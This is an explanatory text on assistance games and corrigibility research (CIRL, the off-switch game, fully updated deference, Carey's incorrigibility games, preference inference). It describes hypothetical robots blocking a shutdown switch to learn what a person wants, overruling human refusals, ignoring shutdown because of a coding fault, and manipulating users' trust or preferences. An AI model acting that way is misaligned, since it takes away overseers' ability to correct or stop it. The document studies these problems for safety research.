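The description is less clear about what kind of fixed objective this is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives its reward as a number at each step. In an assistance game, the robot never sees its reward and must infer it from Ann's behaviour. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to want to hear the word as often as possible, and would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A machine that treats the word as evidence of something else would gain nothing from the trick, because it would spoil that evidence.

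In the discussion below the guide, one commenter objects that a machine cannot tell the label from the truth behind it, so both machines would learn to extract the label. The reply is that this depends on whether the machine's model includes a hidden cause behind the label. That seems right in theory, but the designer still has to make sure that a real machine has such a model.

Treating Ann's tastes as one more hidden fact also ignores that, unlike the shelf, she may behave differently because the robot is watching. Lazarski and Fisac call it a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot learns from one of her moves depends on her whole way of choosing. The simple reduction to a POMDP holds her way of choosing fixed, so the robot can't take advantage of her adapting to it. In their block task, the remedy consisted entirely of that adaptation. POMDPs are generally intractable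 to solve exactly, but in games where the human loses nothing by signalling, Lazarski and Fisac's method needs about as much computation as the version with a known goal. The method depends on modelling a human who chooses her moves with the robot's reaction in mind, which a description that mentions only a hidden variable leaves out.

The two sides mostly use "fixed objective" to mean different things, and a simple test separates the two meanings. If Ann had wanted something else and the machine's design were unchanged, the coffee robot would do exactly what it does now, which is what Russell means by calling this kind of machine decoupled from people. The robot with the envelope, or with Ann's tastes as its hidden θ, would see different evidence and act differently. If instead Ann's wants were unchanged but the designer had made a mistake in the rule for interpreting her, both robots would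 carry on with whatever they had been given, which for the second robot includes a mistaken idea of what her objections mean.

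## When the agent asks, waits or acts

The robot in the off-switch game makes one proposal and gets one yes-or-no answer. A robot that helps Ann for months has more choices. It can ask her a question before it has a plan to propose, put off a decision until she is home, or work out what she wants by watching her. The general assistance game includes all of these options.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight parts. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and the robot doesn't know which the human values more.

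| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Her stock of each item, and the round |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | New items join her stock and the round advances |
| Θ | Possible values of a hidden parameter θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
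| R | Reward, given the state, both actions and θ | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | Prior over the starting state and θ | θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| γ | Discount factor | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. They share the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

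Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general, because each may have a private history that the other must guess. In an assistance game the only private fact is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.5, and otherwise make paperclips". The human, who knows θ, then follows the rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. So at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

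With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential growth without losing the best solution. Their method uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant, and it also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

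The coordinator is imaginary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. A real human and robot have to arrive at matching policies separately. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study how an assistant could learn a matching policy over many rounds when it sees only the human's actions. They measure its progress by *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair received and the reward they would have received under the best joint policies chosen in hindsight.

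### When a question is worth its cost

A question is an action that provides evidence about θ, so the game needs no special rule for asking. The robot should ask if the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption.

Take the robot that is considering a hotel for its owner. If it doesn't ask, the best it can expect is max{E[U], 0}. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it books only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Let c be the cost of interrupting her. The robot should ask if

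E[max(U, 0)] − max{E[U], 0} > c.

The left-hand side equals min{G, L}, the incentive to defer to someone who makes no mistakes. This was 8 for the hotel worth between −40 and 60, and 0.5 for the one worth between −10 and 90. If an interruption lowers the payoff by 1, the robot asks about the first hotel and books the second without asking. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing from an answer, so it never asks.

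By Good's theorem, free information can't lower the robot's expected utility, but answering questions takes Ann's attention. If each question lowers utility by 1 and its answer improves only one booking, by 0.5, a robot that makes 50 bookings a year would never ask. But one answer can improve many bookings. If learning whether she minds street noise improved each booking by 0.1, the answer would be worth 5 over the year, and the robot should ask.

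The rule weighs the risk of a mistake using the robot's own beliefs, so a robot that wrongly thinks a disaster impossible won't ask before causing one. This matters most when nobody can undo the damage. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, drop this assumption and study agents that can ask for help. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns high reward. The gap between its average reward per step and the best policy's shrinks towards zero over time. Under their assumptions, then, an agent that asks for help to stay safe doesn't have to be permanently less useful.

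### Asking is different from deferring

After asking, the robot decides what to do. After deferring, the human does. This matters only when her answers can be wrong.

Suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε below one half, whatever the stakes. A robot that asks can follow her answer or ignore it, so asking is worth max{Δ, 0} before subtracting the cost of asking, c, where Δ is the incentive to defer. If Δ is negative, no answer would change what the robot does, so asking has no value. With this simple kind of error, the robot asks if Δ is greater than c, and it always follows the answer it gets.

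That stops being true if some answers are more reliable than others. Take the hotel that the robot is 90 per cent sure about. Suppose the owner never approves a bad hotel but refuses 2 per cent of the good ones, and always sounds hesitant when she does. She also sounds hesitant in half of her correct refusals. The robot's choices are then worth:

| Robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 |
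| Defer | 39.69 |
| Ask, and obey only a firm refusal | 40.25 |

If asking reduces the payoff by less than 0.25, the robot asks, but it books the hotel anyway if she refuses hesitantly. About 74 per cent of hesitant refusals are correct, but, as before, blocking a good hotel loses far more than allowing a bad one. If the robot's beliefs are wrong, asking can fail to protect her, because the robot can still overrule her refusal.

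In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) call one of the agent's options "ask", which is deferring in the terms used here. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or hand its proposed action to a human, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent hands over and the human oversees, the human's oversight process can replace the action or shut the agent down. If the agent acts on its own, the human can't intervene.

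Overman and Bayati prove that under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the human can't lose by it. One condition is that a single shared quantity, called a *potential*, tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player changes policy. The human's payoff may also contain a part that depends on the agent's choices and lies outside the potential, so the theorem needs a further assumption about the burden of being asked. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for designers to meet when setting penalties, so the guarantee depends on those settings.

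In one simulation, the agent had a fixed route that ran through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's destination and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent and the human learned to use oversight only near the lava, and the agent reached its goal without touching it. Even a supervisor who knows very little about the task can therefore be worth deferring to at the right moments.

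### Waiting for a better moment

Many systems learn a reward function first and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an assistance game with two phases. The averaging result applies in the second phase, because the robot receives no more information from the human.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and others, 2020) examines what a robot gains when one policy handles both learning and acting. In its main example, a robot has to bake a pie for a user who is at work. It can make the crust, which is the same for every filling, and ask about the filling when she gets home.

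An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose Ann is equally likely to want cherry or apple pie, and the right pie is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. Calling her at work subtracts 4 from that value, asking her at home subtracts 0.5, and serving the pie late subtracts 2.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Guess the filling | 7 |
| Call her at work, then bake | 6 |
| Do nothing until she is home, then ask and bake | 7.5 |
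| Make the crust, then ask when she is home | 9.5 |

A robot that has to finish learning before it starts acting can't use the last plan. Designers could let it go back to learning between jobs, but it still wouldn't choose its first steps with the later question in mind.

A robot that learns while it works can also skip questions that may never matter. If none of the fruit is spoiled, it doesn't need to know how Ann wants spoiled fruit thrown away. If she helps with the pie, it may not need to ask about the filling, because it can see which fruit she picks up.

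### Teaching by example

In an assistance game, the human also has a reason to choose actions that inform the robot. The paperclip game, in which the human moves in the first round and the robot in the second, shows when informing the robot is worth some immediate loss.

Someone who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this and sees her make two staples. It concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

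If θ is really 0.49, those staples are worth only 45.9 to her, and she would have been better off with 50 of each, which she can get by making one of each herself. She loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. In general, making one of each is worth 51 over the two rounds and the other plan is worth 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

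Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best one. Teaching raises the expected payoff only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27. The effect was clearer in simulations where a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way from a random starting point. An expert drove straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other rewarding places, and the robot learned more accurately what she valued. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching did better on every measure.

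The robot learned best from a teacher when it expected her to be fairly rational but not perfectly so. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her route. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same route, so she had no way to show it which one was right. An algorithm played the teacher, so the experiment shows that teaching would help, but it doesn't show that people teach well.

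The robot in these simulations still interpreted each route as an expert's, but it could instead expect the human to be teaching it. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up with a higher payoff. Expecting to be taught makes no difference in the paperclip game, because a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each under either interpretation. In the block-building task that Lazarski and Fisac study, the robot's interpretation determines which shape gets built.

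### The limit on reading actions literally

In the block-building task described earlier, the squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the squat shape and the robot gives it a prior probability b. A robot that reads her literally, as if she were working alone, expects a block at the side every time if she wants the squat shape and half the time if she wants the tall one. After seeing a block at the side, its probability for the squat shape is

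b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is below 1/3, this is less than 1/2, so no move of hers could make the robot build the squat shape.

Assuming that she is more rational can't raise the cap, because the formula already assumes she is perfectly rational. The block at the side is at most twice as likely if she wants the squat shape, so it can at most double the odds. Lazarski and Fisac show that a cap like this appears whenever every good move towards the real goal is also a good move towards another one. If the real goal has k equally good moves and its only rival has m, including all of those k, the cap is

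mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

After her move, the robot's probability is above one half only if b is greater than k / (k + m). If k equals m, the robot learns nothing from her move.

The human is stuck partly because the robot can't ask what her goal is. If b is 0.25, the robot expects 1.2 from putting its block on top after her move. Knowing her goal would guarantee 2, so the robot would accept a penalty of up to 0.8 for asking. But if b is 0.01, the answer is worth only about 0.04 to it, and almost any penalty would stop it from asking.

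### How reading actions as teaching removes the limit

Lazarski and Fisac's alternative robot imagines a human who is herself thinking about how a literal robot would respond. If the literal robot never slipped and b were below 1/3, she would have nothing to choose between, because it would build the tall shape whatever she did. They therefore assume that it sometimes picks the worse action, and does so more often when the two actions seem close in value. For b = 0.25 and a moderate amount of noise in the robot's choices, her two moves have these expected payoffs:

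| Her goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wanted the tall shape would gain 0.56 by putting her block on top, because the literal robot would then be less likely to slip. Because of this gain, the alternative robot can treat a block at the side as evidence that whoever placed it wants the squat shape.

A perfectly rational human acts on the gap however small, but one who makes mistakes may not. Let β measure how error-prone she is, as in the off-switch game. With the same noise in the literal robot's choices and b = 0.25, the robot still reads a block at the side correctly if β is below about 0.6. For b = 0.01, β has to be below about 0.004. The literal robot would then build the tall shape almost regardless, so someone who wanted that shape would gain only 0.017 by putting her block on top. She would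 have to notice a difference of about 1 per cent in her payoff and act on it nearly every time, which few people are likely to do.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible play for the whole game under two conditions: no move can be best for more than one goal, and signalling must not reduce the human's reward. The paperclip game meets neither condition, since the human has only three moves to signal infinitely many values of θ, and signalling sometimes reduces her reward by 0.02. A move that is best for several goals only narrows down what she wants, and Lazarski and Fisac leave that case to future work.

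They also argue that this kind of robot is better even if its model of the human is inaccurate, because her actions have more influence over what it does. That influence helps only if she knows how to use it. Suppose a quarter of users want the squat shape and the rest want the tall one, and all of them place their blocks as if they were alone. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong 25 per cent of the time. The robot that expects teaching satisfies everyone who wants the squat shape but misreads half of those who want the tall one, so it is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. Users who learned how this robot interprets each move could get the right shape every time, whereas the literal robot would still build the tall shape for everyone.

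### Leaving things as people have left them

A robot may be able to learn a good deal about what Ann wants from the state of her home when it arrives. If she has lived with a vase for years and it is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it. Shah and colleagues base a learning method on the idea that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.

Suppose the robot thinks Ann is equally likely to care about the vase or not. If she didn't care, each walk across the room would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. If the vase is still unbroken after one walk, the probability that she cares rises to about 67 per cent, and after ten walks it rises to 99.9 per cent. The carpet would look the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about that preference.

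Shah and colleagues' algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, considers all the histories that could have led to the present state. It searches for the reward function that makes that state most likely, assuming a noisily rational person produced the state. The robot then adds this reward to the one its designer wrote.

They tested the method in small grid worlds, comparing it with a robot that followed only the written reward and two that also avoided changing things. One of the two was penalized whenever the world differed from how it had started. In a room with a moving toy train, it immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The other was penalized for making states harder to reach, so it spared the train. But neither would replace the train's battery if the written reward didn't mention the train, because they counted using up a battery as damage. The robot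 using the new method inferred from the missing battery and the running train that the owner wanted the train to run, so it put in the next battery.

The method failed when the vase stood far from anywhere the owner would have walked. An unbroken vase was equally likely whether or not she cared about it, so the method gave the vase a weight close to zero and the robot walked through it. The robots with penalties went around it. Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show the method's properties, and gave it hand-made features and complete knowledge of how each world worked, so the tests demonstrate the idea but are not evidence that it would work in a real house.

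A robot that simply maximized the inferred reward would also tend to do nothing, since by assumption people have already arranged things as they like them. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". He proposes an assistance model that uses the inference as a prior, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

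This lets the robot handle the distant vase better, because it can treat a lack of evidence as doubt rather than as a sign that Ann doesn't care. Suppose it thinks that keeping the vase is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and that walking through it instead of around it adds 1. Breaking the vase without asking is worth 1 on average. Asking first is worth 5.5, because the robot would then break it only if she wanted to be rid of it. So it should ask her unless the interruption would take away more than 4.5, and if she is out, it should go around the vase and ask when she gets back.

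## Deference after learning, and with a wrong model of the human

Once Ann has told a robot whether she wants to keep her vase, it has no more reason to defer to her on that question. If it could learn everything else she wants too, it might stop deferring to her altogether. Yudkowsky's institute calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. The main statement of the problem is an article of that name on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment.

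### Learning instead of deferring

Suppose a robot is replanting Ann's garden. It thinks she is equally likely to want a lawn, flowers or vegetables, and it believes that she knows which. Ann gets a utility of 10 if the robot plants the right kind of garden, 5 if it plants one that is half right, and 0 if it plants the wrong kind. If she switched the robot off and did the work herself, she would plant the right kind but less skilfully, for a utility of 7.

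The robot starts making a lawn, and Ann runs for the off switch. It concludes that she doesn't want a lawn and is equally likely to want flowers or vegetables.

| Robot's option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the lawn | 0 |
| Plant only flowers, or only vegetables | 5 |
| Plant half of each | 5 |
| Let Ann switch it off | 7 |
| Block the switch, find out what she wants, then plant it | 10 |

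Without the last option, the robot would let Ann switch it off. Arbital grants that this could happen even if people were much less capable than the machine. If ten kinds of garden were still possible, a guess or a mixture would be worth 1, and Ann would only have to do better than that.

The last option removes the robot's reason to defer, which was that Ann knew something it didn't. The robot would choose this option even if it might learn the wrong answer, as long as it expected to be right more than 70 per cent of the time. A robot that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself from the switch before it has learned anything.

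Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can't find out what Ann wants. Arbital argues that this would also destroy the reason to defer. Letting her take over is worth 7 only because she would plant flowers if she wanted flowers and vegetables if she wanted vegetables, so the robot could learn what she wants by watching her. If she would do the same thing in both cases, the robot could probably do it better itself. And if the robot couldn't learn what she wants from any possible observation, it would average over the possibilities.

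Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be exactly as corrigible as if its utility function were fixed from the start at the one it would reach after seeing all the evidence it could get. If that function is far from what people want, they are in the same position as if they had written down a bad objective.

To avoid this, the robot would have to treat Ann's run for the switch as a sign that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has taken that sign into account. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner can't believe this, because it corrects for any error it has evidence of. Arbital compares this kind of belief to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which an excellent predictor tells someone choosing between two cities that whichever one they pick will be fatal. The comparison suggests a direction for research, but nobody has turned it into a design.

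### When the switch is not the only source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem at the end of their off-switch paper. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. They write that if the robot had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

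Suppose the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Ann, its guest, and she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4. If the robot could read her old hotel reviews and draw the wrong conclusion from them only 5 per cent of the time, reading them and deciding alone would be worth 16.7. If the two kinds of error are independent, the robot can get 16.75 by reading the reviews first and asking Ann only when it concludes from them that she would dislike the hotel. She could then never stop a booking that the robot wanted to make, because it would ask her only about bookings it was about to drop.

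If Ann never made mistakes, deferring would be worth 18, and no other source could beat that. The garden robot blocks the switch even though Ann knows exactly what she wants, because the switch would not only cancel one action but also deprive her of the robot's skill, which is worth 3 to her. In both cases the robot interferes to prevent what it considers a mistake.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this caveat among the limits of the off-switch result. Whether a machine defers depends on what other information it can get and on how well its uncertainty matches its evidence.

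### Replies to the argument

If the garden robot is right about everything, blocking the switch doesn't harm Ann, because she gets a garden worth 10 instead of 7. If she had known this, she would have told the robot what she wanted and let it work. She loses out only if the robot is mistaken, perhaps about her wishes, its own skill or how often she errs. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is one case of the problem of having a wrong model.

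Arbital agrees with much of this. If designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to people's real values, they could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as it could. But designers want an off switch mainly for the case where they got the prior wrong. Uncertainty about the objective doesn't protect people in that case, because once the machine has finished learning, they are safe only if the learning procedure arrived at the right answer.

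In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Astral Codex Ten, Russell objects that the argument assumes an absurd prior. The blog's example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Russell says a machine could become certain of such an objective only if its designers had given every sensible alternative a probability of zero.

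Russell adds that a slightly wrong utility function could still be very good for people. Suppose the prior rules out the true function but includes one that is "0.1% different", meaning that maximising it gives people at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had. That is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This is correct, but he measures the difference by how much utility people end up with. A function could match someone's preferences on 999 features out of 1,000 and still lead to a terrible outcome if it left out breathable air.

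Russell also questions whether blocking the switch in order to learn is really attractive. He treats it as a proposal to "do nothing, keep observing". If the machine isn't sure that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask. If its waiting is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, so it works only if people's answers are reliable enough.

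Learning may also never finish. Russell expects a machine that is still learning to act cautiously and ask permission, so lasting doubt might always give it some reason to defer. However, a robot can stop deferring long before it is certain. Suppose an action would either help or harm Ann, by the same amount. By the error-rate formula, the robot defers only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is. If she errs 2 per cent of the time, it stops deferring once it puts its own chance of error below 2 per cent. Reaching that point could take a long time for difficult questions, and uncertainty might make machines safer until then.

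Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows a learning rule that would reach the right answer. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether a machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Both also assume that designers can make a machine aim at a person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make machines with other goals accept correction, calls this "a difficult open problem".

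### Obedience as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's deference changes as it learns. In the paper's model, a human orders the robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as a hotel's price and location. The human knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her orders.

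A robot that learns can do better than one that always obeys only if it sometimes disobeys, since otherwise the two would act identically. If its model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of the weights, it never does worse in expectation, and it does strictly better whenever the human isn't perfectly rational. If she is perfectly rational, its best policy is to always obey her.

Milli and colleagues simulated a noisily rational human choosing among ten actions with ten features. As the robot learned, it did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it obeyed less often. In the limit, it followed only the orders that were the best choice. The gain from autonomy was eventually larger with a more error-prone human, but it took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of her preferences.

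Fully updated deference therefore occurs even in this small model, where it benefits the human. The robot learns only from her orders, which eventually make it confident enough to overrule her.

### When the model leaves something out

All of this assumed that the robot's model contained the truth. If the model gives the truth a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, and the robot may become increasingly confident in something false.

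Suppose Ann cares only about quiet, but the robot thinks she must want either the cheapest hotel or the most central one. It watches her choose between a cheap hotel and a central one 20 times. It expects someone who wants a cheap hotel to pick it 90 per cent of the time, and someone who wants a central one to pick the cheap one 10 per cent of the time. The cheap hotel is quieter in 12 of the 20 cases, so she picks it 12 times and the central one 8 times. Each cheap choice multiplies the odds that she wants a cheap hotel by 9, and each central choice divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up with odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, that she wants a cheap hotel, even though she doesn't care about the price.

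In some cases, no number of orders would make the robot obey. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, which we can picture as hotels. One is best on both price and location, another is worst on both, and the third is exactly in between. If Ann orders the middle hotel because it is quiet, a robot that considers only price and location will never book it, because no weighting of those two features makes it the best choice.

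When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could get less reward than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually got as much reward as possible. They recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. In the hotel example, a robot that also considered noise, breakfast and the colour of the curtains could find some reason for Ann's order, so it would be more willing to follow it.

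They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. It relies on a robot that chooses whichever weights make the human's orders most probable. If she is noisily rational, this robot follows her first order whenever any possible weights would make that order the best choice. So with a complete model it should almost always follow a first order. The check has three steps:

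1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in the simulation.
2. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If the answer is "no" too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and obeys from then on.

The robot with this check earned more than the same robot without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The simulated human fitted the robot's assumptions about noise, so these results don't show how the check would perform with real people, who err in more systematic ways.

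A designer of the off-switch game also has to get the prior right. Benavoli and colleagues note that in their version both players know the prior from which the human's preferences are drawn, and that this is unlikely in practice. They leave open whether designers could write priors that favour deferring to people. Such priors would be most useful when the stakes are high.

### Errors that the designer did not foresee

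A robot can have the right list of features and still have a mistake in its code. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this possibility in a series of small games. A human recommends actions to a robot, which can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

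In 10 per cent of cases, the robot's formula for the reward contains a sign error, so it believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The robot still learns about θ from her recommendations, but it takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because both values are greater than 1.

In 5 per cent of cases the error occurs and θ = 1, and she loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. She can get at most 2 in the other cases, so her expected value is negative however well she plays.

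A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. She then gets 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where it can receive the command. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down doesn't work either, because a robot without the fault would then shut down too.

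The robot in these games assigns zero probability to a sign error. Suppose instead that it assigned the error a 1 per cent probability and knew that she recommends an action at random 1 per cent of the time. If she recommended the safe action, the probability that the risky one is worth −50 would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 50 per cent. The robot would then value the risky action at about −11 and follow her advice.

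That solution works only for errors the designer has thought of. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning on this scale is intractable. Real systems will therefore rely on approximations, any of which might contain a bug.

The check that Milli and colleagues propose has the same weakness. In a counterexample from Carey, the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and whenever the robot tries to perform it, it performs the bad one. During the trial period the human keeps ordering the good action, and under the robot's model her orders match its predictions perfectly. The robot passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

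Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. A small module that people can verify separately should be able to override the robot, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. The games show that the off-switch theorem doesn't protect against an error that the robot's model excludes, but their probabilities and losses are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors would be.

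### Whether behaviour reveals an objective

Even a designer who made no programming errors would have to decide how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine this relationship. The paper describes a person as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

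Suppose Ann always chooses coffee over tea. She might like coffee and choose what she likes. She might like tea and always choose the opposite. Or she might not care, and pick coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. This ambiguity can remain even if the machine can predict everything Ann will ever do, whereas the ambiguity in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning largely disappears if the machine can watch a rational person in enough different situations.

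When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help identify what a person wants. Changing "Ann wants coffee and chooses well" to "Ann wants the opposite and chooses badly" hardly lengthens the program. Explanations in which she has no preferences at all are among the simplest that fit.

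A realistic explanation is probably much more complex, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part of their case informally and state it as a conjecture.

This ambiguity would remove the robot's reason to defer. Suppose the robot with the first hotel thought Ann was equally likely to choose what is best for her or what is worst. Deferring would be worth 18 in the first case and −8 in the second, for an average of 5. This is the same as deferring to a fair coin, so the robot would book the hotel without asking.

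Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and designers could give machines the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. There is already one in the off-switch game, which assumes that a person is more likely to allow an action if it is better for her.

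Poor assumptions about how to infer what people want could be dangerous. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote and rewrote his article several times, and asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. On his worst days he has also wished that the world didn't exist, and he is glad that no superintelligent machine was there to carry out the wish.

### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

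There may also be no single utility function to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can fully represent what people value. For instance, the designer of a content moderation system has to balance free expression against users' safety, and on this view no weighting of the two is correct.

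An assistance game lets the machine be uncertain about *which* utility function a person has. Spizzirri points out that this isn't the same as being uncertain about *whether* she has one. If she doesn't, the machine's prior again gives no probability to her real preferences.

One reply is to give the human several utility functions. Suppose Ann has a job offer that would be good for her career but bad for her family life. Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to such cases by scoring each option on every utility separately. One option *dominates* another only if it is better when the robot compares all the scores. They prove that no other option dominates deferring if the human makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain.

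This result is weaker than the original theorem, because accepting the job on Ann's behalf might not be dominated either, and the robot would then have no reason to prefer deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often in these cases, since several utilities are harder to learn than one, but they don't prove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach and treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game.

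Spizzirri replies that keeping several scales only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually do one thing. It can then use some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision isn't practical. This is a serious objection to a machine that is supposed to learn what people want and then act alone. It is a much weaker objection to deferring, because if no weighting is correct, there is good reason to let Ann decide about her own job.

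### Preferences that change

In the assistance game, θ never changes. Real people's tastes do change, and a machine that lives with someone can influence them.

Suppose the robot's tea is worth 6 to Ann and its coffee is worth 2. With a few weeks of gentle encouragement, it could change her tastes so that its coffee would be worth 10 to her. It should keep making tea if it goes by her present tastes, but change them if it goes by the tastes she would have afterwards. More information about what she wants today wouldn't tell it which tastes to use, so the designer has to decide.

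In a more worrying example from Spizzirri, designers train an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important. The assistant becomes part of users' lives and builds a rapport with them, since users who trust it are easier to help. They then agree to things they would never have approved without that relationship. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time, but the approval no longer protects users as the designers intended.

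Russell's model requires the machine to keep learning. Spizzirri agrees that this is an improvement and that assistance games are less rigid than a fixed objective, but the machine would still interpret everything it learned through a framework its designers had fixed in advance. Continual learning can also give a machine a stronger incentive to influence people's preferences. A robot that always serves Ann's latest tastes, and measures its future success by them, can gain by making her easier to please.

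Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as a machine pushing someone into situations where she acts very badly by her own reward function. This could cover a user whose trust in an assistant leads her to approve things that are bad for her. It doesn't cover Ann's switch to coffee if the robot judges her by her new tastes, because by those tastes she is choosing well.

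## Accepting shutdown without uncertainty about the objective

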